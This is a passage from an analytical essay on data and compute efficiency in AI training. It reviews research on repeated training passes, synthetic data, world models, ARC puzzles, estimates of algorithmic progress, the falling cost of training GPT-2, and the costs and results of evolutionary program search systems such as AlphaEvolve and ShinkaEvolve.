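Mandal and colleagues later increased the saving to a factor of 12.9. Their method saves a copy of the model after every two passes, then makes large changes to its parameters so that it settles on a somewhat different solution. Each new copy also learns from the predictions of the one before. At the end, the program combines the copies, giving more weight to those that correct the others' mistakes. The largest run saved 480 copies over 960 passes.

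Those passes add up to 96 billion tokens, about 75 times as many as ordinary training would need to reach the same loss. The difference in compute is even larger, because the network is deeper than the ones in the comparison and runs ten of its layers five times for each token. The 75-fold figure also leaves out the many settings the team tried before the final run. Training on 13 times as much text, if it were available, would have taken far less compute.

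Saving data is starting to take less extra compute, though. The new method matched an earlier ensemble using 56 passes instead of 256. Each of its passes takes more compute, so the total compute probably fell by a factor closer to 2.5 than to 4.5.

### Making new training data

A developer who has run out of text can also generate more. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang and colleagues (2025) found pairs of related documents in a collection and trained a model to write one from the other. They then used that model to generate new documents to add to the training data. Because the model was trained on the same collection, the method doesn't depend on a stronger model's knowledge, although the team used an existing model to find the pairs.

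The experiments used models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters and up to a trillion training tokens. Mixing real and generated text worked better than repeating the real text. The mixture achieved up to about 60 per cent of the improvement in question answering that came from having 20 times as much real text. In each comparison, the models were trained on the same number of tokens, but finding the pairs, training the generator model and generating the documents took extra compute.

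In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) seemed to have found a way to save both data and compute. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that each change step by step under a rule that depends only on the cell's neighbours. The team used small random neural networks as the rules and turned the grids into sequences of tokens. To predict the next token, a language model has to work out the hidden rule, which might be good practice for finding patterns in language.

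They trained models on 164 million of these tokens before moving on to ordinary text. This lowered perplexity by up to 6 per cent and helped the models learn up to 1.6 times faster. It also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The result looks much weaker after a retest by Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They trained a 400-million-parameter model on about 9 billion tokens of text and found a similar gain of 5.4 per cent. They then changed the range of the random starting values for the model's token representations. This improved the model without the warm-up by 9 per cent, and the automata no longer made any difference.

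The team also tested whether training on automata was a good use of compute. With 100 million tokens of real text and a compute budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP, using any of the budget on automata made the model worse than using it all on repeated passes over the text. When automata training was added to the normal budget, it helped models with 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but not those with 1 billion. One possible reason is that the models forgot what they had learned from the automata as soon as they switched to English.

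Several groups had reported that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words anywhere in a text, learn more from limited data than ordinary language models do. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) compared the two on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. Most of the diffusion model's advantage therefore came from poor settings for the ordinary model. Hiding some of the input words while training an ordinary model still helps, but Xu and colleagues estimate that it helps only as much as having about 1.3 times the data, and it roughly doubles the compute for each training step.

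### Practice without new experience

An agent that practises in a world model learns roughly like this:

1. The agent plays the real game and records what it saw, what it did and how it scored.
2. It trains the world model to predict, from a situation and an action, what will happen next and what reward will follow.
3. It goes back to a recorded situation and uses the world model to predict the results of actions it didn't take, often many moves ahead.
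4. It adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to favour those with the best predicted results.
5. It plays the real game again, and the new records correct the world model where its predictions were wrong.

The method is only as good as the world model's predictions, because an agent that practises in a faulty model learns moves that work there but fail in the real game.

EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, uses its world model to compare possible actions before each move, and goes back over old games as its predictions improve. The team tested it on Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games in which an agent gets 100,000 moves per game, or about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, its average was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. The first EfficientZero had scored 1.94 and 1.09, roughly what DeepMind's earlier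 DQN program achieved with 500 times as much play. Atari 100k doesn't limit compute, and searching before every move takes many more calculations than choosing a move without searching. EfficientZero V2 still does badly at some games where a player must explore for a long time before scoring points.

Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. It learned a world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised inside that model (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025). It did much better than earlier agents that had learned from 100 times as much video, though it found diamonds in fewer than one in 100 attempts. The model needed the players' keystrokes for only 100 hours of the recordings to learn most of what the actions do. The system has about 2 billion parameters, and the team trained it on at least 256 of Google's AI chips, so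 learning from less data still took a lot of compute.

World models are most useful where real experience is slow, dangerous or expensive, as in robotics. They are less useful in programming, where an agent can often run the code and see what happens. They could be more useful in AI research, where reliably predicting the result of a large training run would save compute as well as data. Success at Atari and Minecraft is weak evidence that such predictions are possible, because an agent can watch millions of moves in a game but only a small number of large training runs.

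### Learning from a few puzzles

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure learning from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid.

In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a network with only 7 million parameters that runs the same two layers repeatedly to improve a draft answer. After training on about 1,000 puzzles and many altered copies of them, it solved 45 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent of the harder ARC-AGI-2. Several language models with more than 10,000 times as many parameters did worse. Training took two or three days on four H100 GPUs.

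The small network saved both data and compute on grid puzzles, but it can't do anything else. Its training data included the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not the answers, so it needs more training before it can attempt a new puzzle. Researchers also supplied human knowledge by adding recoloured and rotated copies of the puzzles, which taught the network that the rules usually don't depend on colour or direction.

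Small specialised systems have achieved moderate scores on ARC-AGI-2 cheaply, but the highest score came from a far larger system. NVIDIA's team won the ARC Prize 2025 contest, which sets strict limits on compute and time, by generating extra puzzles and continuing to train its model during the test. The model solved 24 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 for about 20 cents a puzzle, not counting the cost of preparing it. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6 per cent in February 2026.

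Another objection is that ARC tests how well a solver sees, as well as how efficiently it learns. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) treats each puzzle as a picture and trains a small image network on puzzles that have been shifted and enlarged. The network scored 60 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, about the human average, without any training on language. People also come to these puzzles after years of looking at objects, much like the players who already knew what ladders and spikes were for.

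Chollet designed ARC to require only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as how objects behave, how to count and simple geometry, which makes it a fairer comparison between people. A neural network starts with none of this knowledge, so its score depends partly on how much its designers build in.

### Data saved and compute spent

This table puts the experiments in order of their effect on compute:

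| Experiment | Data | Compute | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Saved data and compute, or did better with the same amount of both** | | | | |
| Slowrun entry, 15-minute track | 100 million tokens | 2 H100-hours | First entry, 6 H100-hours | Slightly lower loss |
| Larger model, fewer passes | 500 million tokens | 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Smaller model, same data and compute | Perplexity of 17.7, down from 20.4 |
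| Small recursive network | About 1,000 puzzles | 200–300 H100-hours | Much larger language models | 45% on ARC-AGI-1, better than several of them |
| **Saved data with the same compute** | | | | |
| Four passes over the text | A quarter of the text | Unchanged | One pass over all the text | Almost equal loss |
| **Saved data with extra compute** | | | | |
| Hidden input words | 200–400 million tokens | About 2× per step | Same model without hidden words | 1.3× data saving |
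| Ensemble of five models | 200 million tokens | About 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Best ordinary training | 3.75× data saving |
| Combining 480 copies | 100 million tokens | More than 75× | Ordinary training on more text | 12.9× data saving |
| Generated documents | A twentieth of the text | Extra for writing the documents | Training on all the text | Up to 60% of the improvement |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2 hours per game | Search before every move | DQN, with 500× the play | Higher scores |
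| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 hours of video | At least 256 AI chips | Agents with 100× the video | First diamonds without playing |
| **No benefit at equal compute** | | | | |
| Cellular automata | 100 million tokens | 10¹⁸ FLOP | Repeating the text | Higher loss |

The gains in the first two rows are relative to other methods of training on scarce data. Neither result shows that a developer with plenty of text could match ordinary training with less compute.

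Most of the language experiments used fewer than 2 billion tokens, while frontier models train on tens of trillions. Kim and colleagues tested their methods on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the data saving stayed about the same. Their fitted curves suggest the saving would continue at larger scales, but frontier training uses about 10,000 times as many tokens as their largest test. The benefit of cellular automata disappeared when the amount of text increased only tenfold.

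Even if the largest saving, 12.9 times, did carry over, it would be small compared with the gap of at least 50,000 times between frontier models and people. Using 75 times as much compute also raises the cost of a $10 training run to only $750, which a university can easily afford, but it raises the cost of a $100 million run to $7.5 billion.

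## Where past efficiency gains came from

Researchers have also found many ways to train equally good models with less compute, and they have published most of them. A small developer can copy a published method for free, but it may save them less compute than it saves a large developer. This was probably true of the most valuable methods of the past decade.

In the best-known measurement of this progress, Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on past language models. They estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. By this estimate, methods in 2023 were 22,000 times as efficient as in 2012. They assumed that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, so a student with one chip would have saved the same proportion as Google.

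Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Ho wrote in February 2026, gives the rate as about threefold a year, but with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The calculation also falsely assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

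### Testing one method at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They measured each method's compute-equivalent gain, the compute an older method needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the newer one needs. If the older method takes six hours and the newer one takes two on the same chip, the gain is three.

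The team started with a small modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They then ran ablations, replacing one part at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer part | Gain over the older part |
| --- | --- |
| Activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.44× |
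| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters | 1.67× |
| Schedule for changing the learning rate | Less than 1.05× |

These gains are small, and combining them yields less than multiplying them would suggest. When the team replaced four parts at once, multiplying the separate results predicted a 3.55-fold gain for the modern version, but the measured gain was only 1.33-fold. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The measured gain was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplication.

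Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Ford Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Anyone who tested each old part in a modern car would therefore overestimate how much each invention contributed.

Some methods were too hard to test at this size, so the team took estimates from other papers. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), 3 for better training data, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a total gain of about 76-fold, which is 290 times smaller than the original estimate.

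### Gains that grow with compute

The missing factor could come from methods that save more compute on larger runs. To test this, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted the same kind of formula to each:

L = 1.9 + A/Cᵃ

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the unavoidable part of the loss. For the LSTM, A is 39.7 and *a* is 0.067. For the modern Transformer, A is 86.2 and *a* is 0.093. The Transformer's larger exponent means that its loss falls faster as compute increases. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute each design needs for the same result:

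| LSTM's compute (FLOP) | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7× |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94× |
| 10²² | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340× |

The efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in training compute. A Transformer can match the performance of an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP using a seventh of the compute, and that of an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP using less than a three-hundredth.

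The other scale-dependent improvement was the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data. An earlier rule, published in 2020 by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, put most extra compute into larger models. It wastes little compute in small training runs but a larger share in bigger ones. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of a frontier model in 2023.

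At that 2023 scale, they estimate a gain of 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule and 2.6-fold from everything else. Together these make about 3,360-fold, within a factor of 6.5 of Ho's estimate. Because the gains multiply, their shares are best compared on a log scale, where the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, the two scale-dependent changes, account for 88 per cent of the total. With 10¹⁶ FLOP of training compute, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would predict over ten years.

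Nearly all of this is extrapolation. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an old Nvidia chip. The largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so only the first row of the table above lies within the range the team tested, and the 2023 frontier is about 100,000 times beyond that range. Over that distance, a small error in the exponents greatly changes the estimate. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The paper's abstract gives 6,930-fold, twice the figure in its main text.

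The LSTM may also have had an unfair disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did for SGD, an older training rule that researchers had long considered much worse than its successors. Earlier studies of other tasks had mixed results on whether Transformers improve faster with scale. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that they do in speech recognition, but Bansal and colleagues found in 2022 that Transformers and designs that were part LSTM improved at similar rates in translation.

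The evidence that scale-dependent gains exist is stronger than the evidence for their exact size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but both studies find that the gain grows with compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant factor of two. If the newer studies are right, large developers gained even more from mixture-of-experts than the reconstruction implies.

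Scale-dependent gains also make progress in methods hard to distinguish from increases in compute. Suppose researchers invent nothing new, and developers train the same mixture-of-experts design with more compute each year. Their methods will seem to improve by about 63 per cent a year if the baseline is an LSTM, but not at all if it is an ordinary Transformer and the gain from mixture-of-experts models is assumed to stay twofold. A developer whose compute stays constant will see no improvement against either baseline.

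### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test different training data, and data may have been the main source of progress for small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models with combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

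At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12-fold gain, while changing the recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection came from a much larger web crawl, from which a trained classifier chose the text that would help a model most. The combined improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give.

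Small developers benefit from these collections because anyone can download them. Careful data selection may even help them more than it helps frontier developers. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has too little capacity to spend any on poor text, while a large one can learn from almost anything. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited by Forethought, found that filtering helps small training runs but does harm when there is enough compute.

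However, frontier developers have other data. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning, and don't release the results. Patel and Han also point out that their experiments don't measure much of the value of better recipes. Many of the changes since 2019 stop very large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. They save no compute in a small run, but the largest models might be impossible to train without them.

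### What 809 released models show

Records of released models cover a far wider range of compute than these experiments. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected the training compute and scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, with a correction for guessing. The team fitted this equation:

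ln(score/(1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of the score, which can keep rising as the score approaches 100 per cent. The period term represents progress that all developers share. The developer term represents a company's "secret sauce", any lasting advantage that its compute doesn't explain. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

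Any of these terms can be converted into an equivalent increase in compute. For example, with the same compute, models from the last period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, so the improvement was equivalent to using 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5, times as much compute.

Developers differed by much more than that. Microsoft and Nvidia got about 61 times as much out of their compute as the small developers in the data, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Even within one company, after adjusting for release date, the model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th.

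At the frontier, compute had grown so much that these differences mattered less. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 per cent. The best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6 per cent with about 5,000 times the compute, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. The extra compute would have added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3, but GPT-4.5 scored 1.3 lower than these three factors predicted. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance to compute.

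That figure depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose compute OpenAI has never published. The team used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai and acknowledged that such estimates are very uncertain. When they left out every model whose data came from that site, DeepSeek V3 became the best model in the last period, with 73.2 per cent. Its gain over Llama 2 was 1.8 in log-odds, of which extra compute accounted for 1.5.

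Even this probably overstates the contribution of compute. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses about 37 billion for each token. The paper's compute figure matches a calculation with all 671 billion. Counting only the parameters in use makes the training compute 18 times smaller and reduces the contribution of compute to about 0.5 of the 1.8. A full correction would recalculate compute for every mixture-of-experts model and fit the equation again. But on this rough calculation, better methods and data explain most of DeepSeek's lead over Llama 2, and compute explains only about a quarter.

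The equation also assumes that every improvement multiplies compute by the same factor at all scales, so it can't separate the effect of more compute from that of methods that work better with more compute. In another test, the team let the value of compute change over time, and it rose, as it would if new methods favoured large runs. If the measured rise is accurate, the gain from newer methods grew by about 60 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute. But the statistical error was larger than the rise, so the test doesn't show whether recent progress has favoured scale.

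The data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Most leading models since then have been reasoning models. With the ten excluded reasoning models added, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor. Results on a mathematics benchmark were similar to those on MMLU-Pro, with a shared gain of 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Neither benchmark measures the long tasks that developers now train agents to do.

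Reasoning models could still favour large developers. A model learns to reason partly by attempting problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed, so it has to succeed sometimes before it can learn this way. Forethought mentions reports that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones under this kind of training. Nobody has yet measured how the compute-equivalent gain from this training changes with scale.

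### The teacher's compute

Below the frontier, the same records seem to show a very large improvement in efficiency. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6 per cent on MMLU-Pro and took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18 per cent with about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. Mertens and colleagues report a nearly 8,000-fold reduction when they include small developers, but don't publish the details of that comparison.

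However, Nvidia made Minitron 4B by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-4, and training what was left to imitate the original. Training Nemotron-4 on 8 trillion tokens had taken about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. If we include that, the compute behind Minitron's score of 18 per cent was almost six times Flan-UL2's, not a fiftieth of it. Counting all of that compute towards Minitron is also unfair, because Nemotron-4 is a stronger model and Nvidia could use it to make other small models. But a developer without a larger model to start from could not have trained Minitron 4B with only 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

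In distillation, a small model learns from a larger "teacher" model. Estimates of training compute usually count only the smaller model, so distillation looks like an improvement in method. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance for 3 per cent of the compute, which looks like a 30-fold improvement. Training a small model on text written by a larger one has the same effect. Microsoft's Phi models learned partly from such text, which probably helps to explain why Microsoft looks 61 times as efficient as a small developer. Mertens and colleagues do list teacher models among the possible ingredients of secret sauce.

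Distillation can still give a small developer a good model for little compute, as long as someone with a large cluster has trained the teacher and allows its use. But it can't advance the frontier unless somebody trains a better teacher.

### Did researchers look for methods that suit small runs?

Methods may have favoured large runs because researchers were looking for methods that did. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this argument in an appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Economists call the idea directed technical change. Inventors work on whatever pays best, so the direction of progress depends on prices and resources. AI companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed amount.

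Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple formulas for capability. The usual one multiplies the quality of the methods by compute. If compute is 10 and quality rises from 10 to 1,000, capability rises from 100 to 10,000. In an extreme version of scale-dependent progress, quality counts only up to the amount of compute, so the same improvement leaves capability at 100 until the developer buys more chips. In that case, an AI system that improved its own methods on a fixed cluster would soon stop getting better.

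They think the results of Gundlach and colleagues rule out the first formula for past progress. Experiments on such small models can't justify that much confidence. But they expect the pattern to depend on what researchers aim for. If compute stopped growing, or if someone told an AI to improve itself on a fixed budget, researchers might turn to methods that get more out of small runs. Rapid self-improvement would then still be possible.

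This is a reasonable objection to projecting the past forward, and we can't settle it from the historical record because frontier compute grew throughout the period. Still, people always had reason to look for such methods. University researchers have worked on small budgets for years, and any company would have made a fortune from a method that made a small run perform like one a thousand times larger.

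Recognising the best methods may also require a lot of compute. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers at the University of Chicago reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and test. The Transformer is only a partial example, because on the fitted curves it was already seven times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁶ FLOP. A small laboratory could have seen that it was better, but not that its advantage would grow to several hundredfold with scale.

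### The falling cost of GPT-2

If people can find better methods for small runs by searching for them, we might expect the cost of reproducing OpenAI's GPT-2, a popular target for programmers with modest budgets, to fall quickly. Cunningham and colleagues state in a footnote that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That would be about 2.5-fold a year, which matches Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for the frontier, as Cunningham and colleagues summarize it.

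The footnote doesn't give a source or mention hardware, but its number is close to the reduction in training cost that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reported in January 2026. Karpathy maintains nanochat, a public program for training small language models. According to his announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), nanochat could train a model that beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests for about $73, while GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train. He rounded the reduction to 600-fold.

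That figure does include hardware. We can estimate how much by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and their advertised top speed, which is about 123 trillion operations a second for Google's TPU v3 and 989 trillion for the H100:

| | OpenAI, 2019 | nanochat, January 2026 | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 32 TPU v3 | 8 H100 | |
| Hours | 168 | 3.04 | 55× |
| Price per chip-hour | $8 | $3 | 2.7× |
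| Total cost | $43,000 | $73 | 590× |
| Most FLOP the chips could have done | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 8.7 × 10¹⁹ | 27× |

Cheaper computing accounts for a factor of about 22, and the remaining 27-fold reduction comes from using less computing. That 27-fold reduction includes gains from better training data and programs that keep the chips busier, as well as from better algorithms. The project's documentation on Mintlify credits "advances across the entire stack".

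The 700-fold figure may be a slightly later record from the same project. At the same prices, that run would have cost about $61 and taken two and a half hours. If the figure does come from that project, it includes hardware gains, and Cunningham and colleagues were wrong to credit all of it to algorithms. If it comes from elsewhere, they would need to show that both runs used equivalent chips.

A 27-fold reduction over seven years is about 1.6-fold a year, close to Patel and Han's 1.57-fold and to the 1.5-fold that Cunningham and colleagues take from Gundlach's team for small models. These estimates use different methods, but all of them rely on small runs and on a starting point the researchers chose. If they are right, ten years of progress would cut the compute a small developer needs for a given result about 100-fold. At the frontier rate of 2.5-fold a year, the cut would be nearly 10,000-fold.

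The GPT-2 record also gives some idea of how much people can improve small runs when they deliberately try. Their progress has been steady but far smaller than the 700-fold gain in methods that the footnote suggests. Far fewer people have worked on this target than on frontier models, so a larger or automated effort might do better. Cheaper chips have lowered the dollar cost further, and an individual can now easily afford a training run that would have required a research grant in 2019.

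## Experiments with evolutionary program search

People found the efficiency gains described so far. In evolutionary program search, a language model writes many versions of a program, and test results determine which ones to build on. Google DeepMind has used it to speed up the training of its own models, and Sakana AI cites it as evidence that self-improvement can run on modest compute.

### How the search works

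DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe, works like this:

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that gives any version a score.
2. The system picks a parent from its archive of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
3. A language model reads these programs and their scores, then writes a new version.
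4. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it.
5. The system stores the result in the archive and returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve's archive keeps good programs of several different kinds, not just the highest scorers, because a lower-scoring program may contain an idea that proves useful later. AlphaEvolve also divides the programs into "islands" that evolve separately, so that variants of one early success don't crowd out the other programs.

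A common test problem is to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The model usually writes a program that searches for a good arrangement. The evaluator runs the program, checks that no circles overlap, and adds up the radii.

FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, needed millions of samples from a language model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Part of the improvement came from better models. FunSearch used small models and did not benefit from larger ones, but AlphaEvolve did worse when Novikov and colleagues restricted it to a single small model. AlphaEvolve therefore needs fewer samples partly because of the compute already spent on training its models.

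### How ShinkaEvolve reduces the evaluation count

Sakana AI's version chooses parents by a formula that Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, set out. Each program's chance of selection is proportional to:

1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − median))) × 1/(1 + number of offspring)

The first part of the weight is higher for programs with high scores, and the second is higher for programs that the system has rarely used. For example, a program that scores 0.1 above the median and already has nine offspring gets 0.73 for its score and 0.1 for its use, which multiply to a weight of 0.073. An untried program at the median has a weight of 0.5, so the system is about seven times as likely to choose it. In tests on circle packing, always choosing the best program worked well at first but soon stalled, and always returning to the starting program did worst.

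ShinkaEvolve also filters out near-copies before testing them. It converts each new program into a list of numbers that represents its content and compares this list with those of other programs on the same island. If the similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model can assess whether the difference matters. This filter greatly improved results for a given number of evaluations. But each rejected program still incurs the cost of the model call that wrote it, so the filter saves much more money when tests are expensive.

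ShinkaEvolve chooses among several language models, favouring those whose changes have recently produced large improvements while still trying the others occasionally. Lange and colleagues describe the advantage over random choice as significant in one part of the paper and slight in another.

### The circle-packing results

| System | Language model | Evaluations | Sum of radii |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
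| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 | Not published | 2.6359 |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 | 460 | 2.6343 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Several, including Claude Sonnet 4 | 150 | 2.6360 |
| SkyDiscover | GPT-5 | 89 | 2.6360 |
| ASI-Evolve | GPT-5-mini | 17 | 2.6360 |

ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's circle-packing result by about 0.005 per cent. Its evaluator allowed tiny overlaps between circles, which the team later removed by shrinking every circle very slightly. A second run with an exact evaluator found an arrangement almost as good but needed more evaluations.

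The system also had help from its prompt, which gave the best known result as 2.635, suggested placing circles at the corners and edges, and named a suitable optimisation routine, SLSQP. The winning program used both suggestions. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran ShinkaEvolve three times with these hints and three times with almost none. It matched the published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of the other three. Six runs are too few to measure the effect well, but they show why evaluation counts from systems with different prompts aren't comparable.

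Gideoni and colleagues also compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems. Gideoni did part of this work as an intern at Sakana AI. The first method prompts a model repeatedly with the same question and keeps the best program. The second gives the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores, and prompts it for more. With a budget of $20 per method for each problem, the first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the second on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so its ranking is uncertain, but most of its elaborate process for selecting programs may be unnecessary.

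How people set up the problem mattered more. On one of the nine problems, AlphaEvolve and the three other methods all lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, the three methods they reran reached 0.3482. This improvement was about 20 times as large, and it came from a step that people do in these systems.

### What one run costs

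Gideoni and colleagues estimate that ShinkaEvolve's 150-evaluation run cost about $12, or 8 cents per candidate. The account below assumes token counts consistent with this total, GPT-4.1's 2025 prices of $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, and ten minutes on one processor core for each test.

| Item | Per candidate | 150 candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading earlier programs and instructions | 15,000 tokens, 3 cents | $4.50 |
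| Writing the new program, including retries | 6,000 tokens, 4.8 cents | $7.20 |
| Testing it | 10 minutes, about 1 cent | $1.25 |
| Total | About 9 cents | About $13 |

Nearly all the cost is for inference. If only one run in three succeeds, as in the test without hints, each success costs closer to $40. The account also omits the work of writing the evaluator and any failed attempts during development.

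The largest omission is the compute used to train the language models. Their developers haven't published this figure, but DeepSeek V3 can serve as a stand-in. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At two operations per parameter for each token, processing the run's 3.2 million tokens would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the training compute.

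A customer who rents the model can reasonably ignore most of the training compute, because it is spread across millions of users. If the model processes 10¹⁵ tokens in its lifetime, this run's share of the training adds only about 4 per cent to the run's compute. But a country that wants to run such searches without depending on anyone else's models would have to pay for all of the training.

Downloading an open-weight model is a cheaper way to gain some independence. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports good results relative to cost with such models. With matched budgets, its system beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems.

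### ALE-Agent's contest win

In December 2025, Sakana AI's ALE-Agent came first in a four-hour programming contest with 804 human participants. The task was to plan production in a factory where some machines make apples and others make more machines. ALE-Agent wrote many programs at once, summarised what had worked, and used the summaries to write better programs. It found a method that the problem's author hadn't expected.

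The agent made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro, or about one every three seconds. The calls cost about $1,000, and cloud computing and other expenses brought the total to $1,300. Sakana AI didn't publish the number of programs the agent tested, so we can't compare it with ShinkaEvolve's.

Sakana AI has given conflicting explanations for the win. In the announcement of its self-improvement laboratory, it credits "massive inference-time scaling" along with learning from failures, but later says that the agent won "not by burning more inference". Its report on the contest supports the first explanation, because there the company says that the method needs a high volume of calls and that it aims to move away from this reliance. Learning from failures may have made each call more useful, but the company says it does not yet know which parts of the design mattered most.

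The contest shows that $1,300 can buy an excellent result on a hard problem, if the buyer can rent frontier models. But this was ALE-Agent's best result, and its rating over all its contests would place it 66th among active participants.

### Searching for better AI

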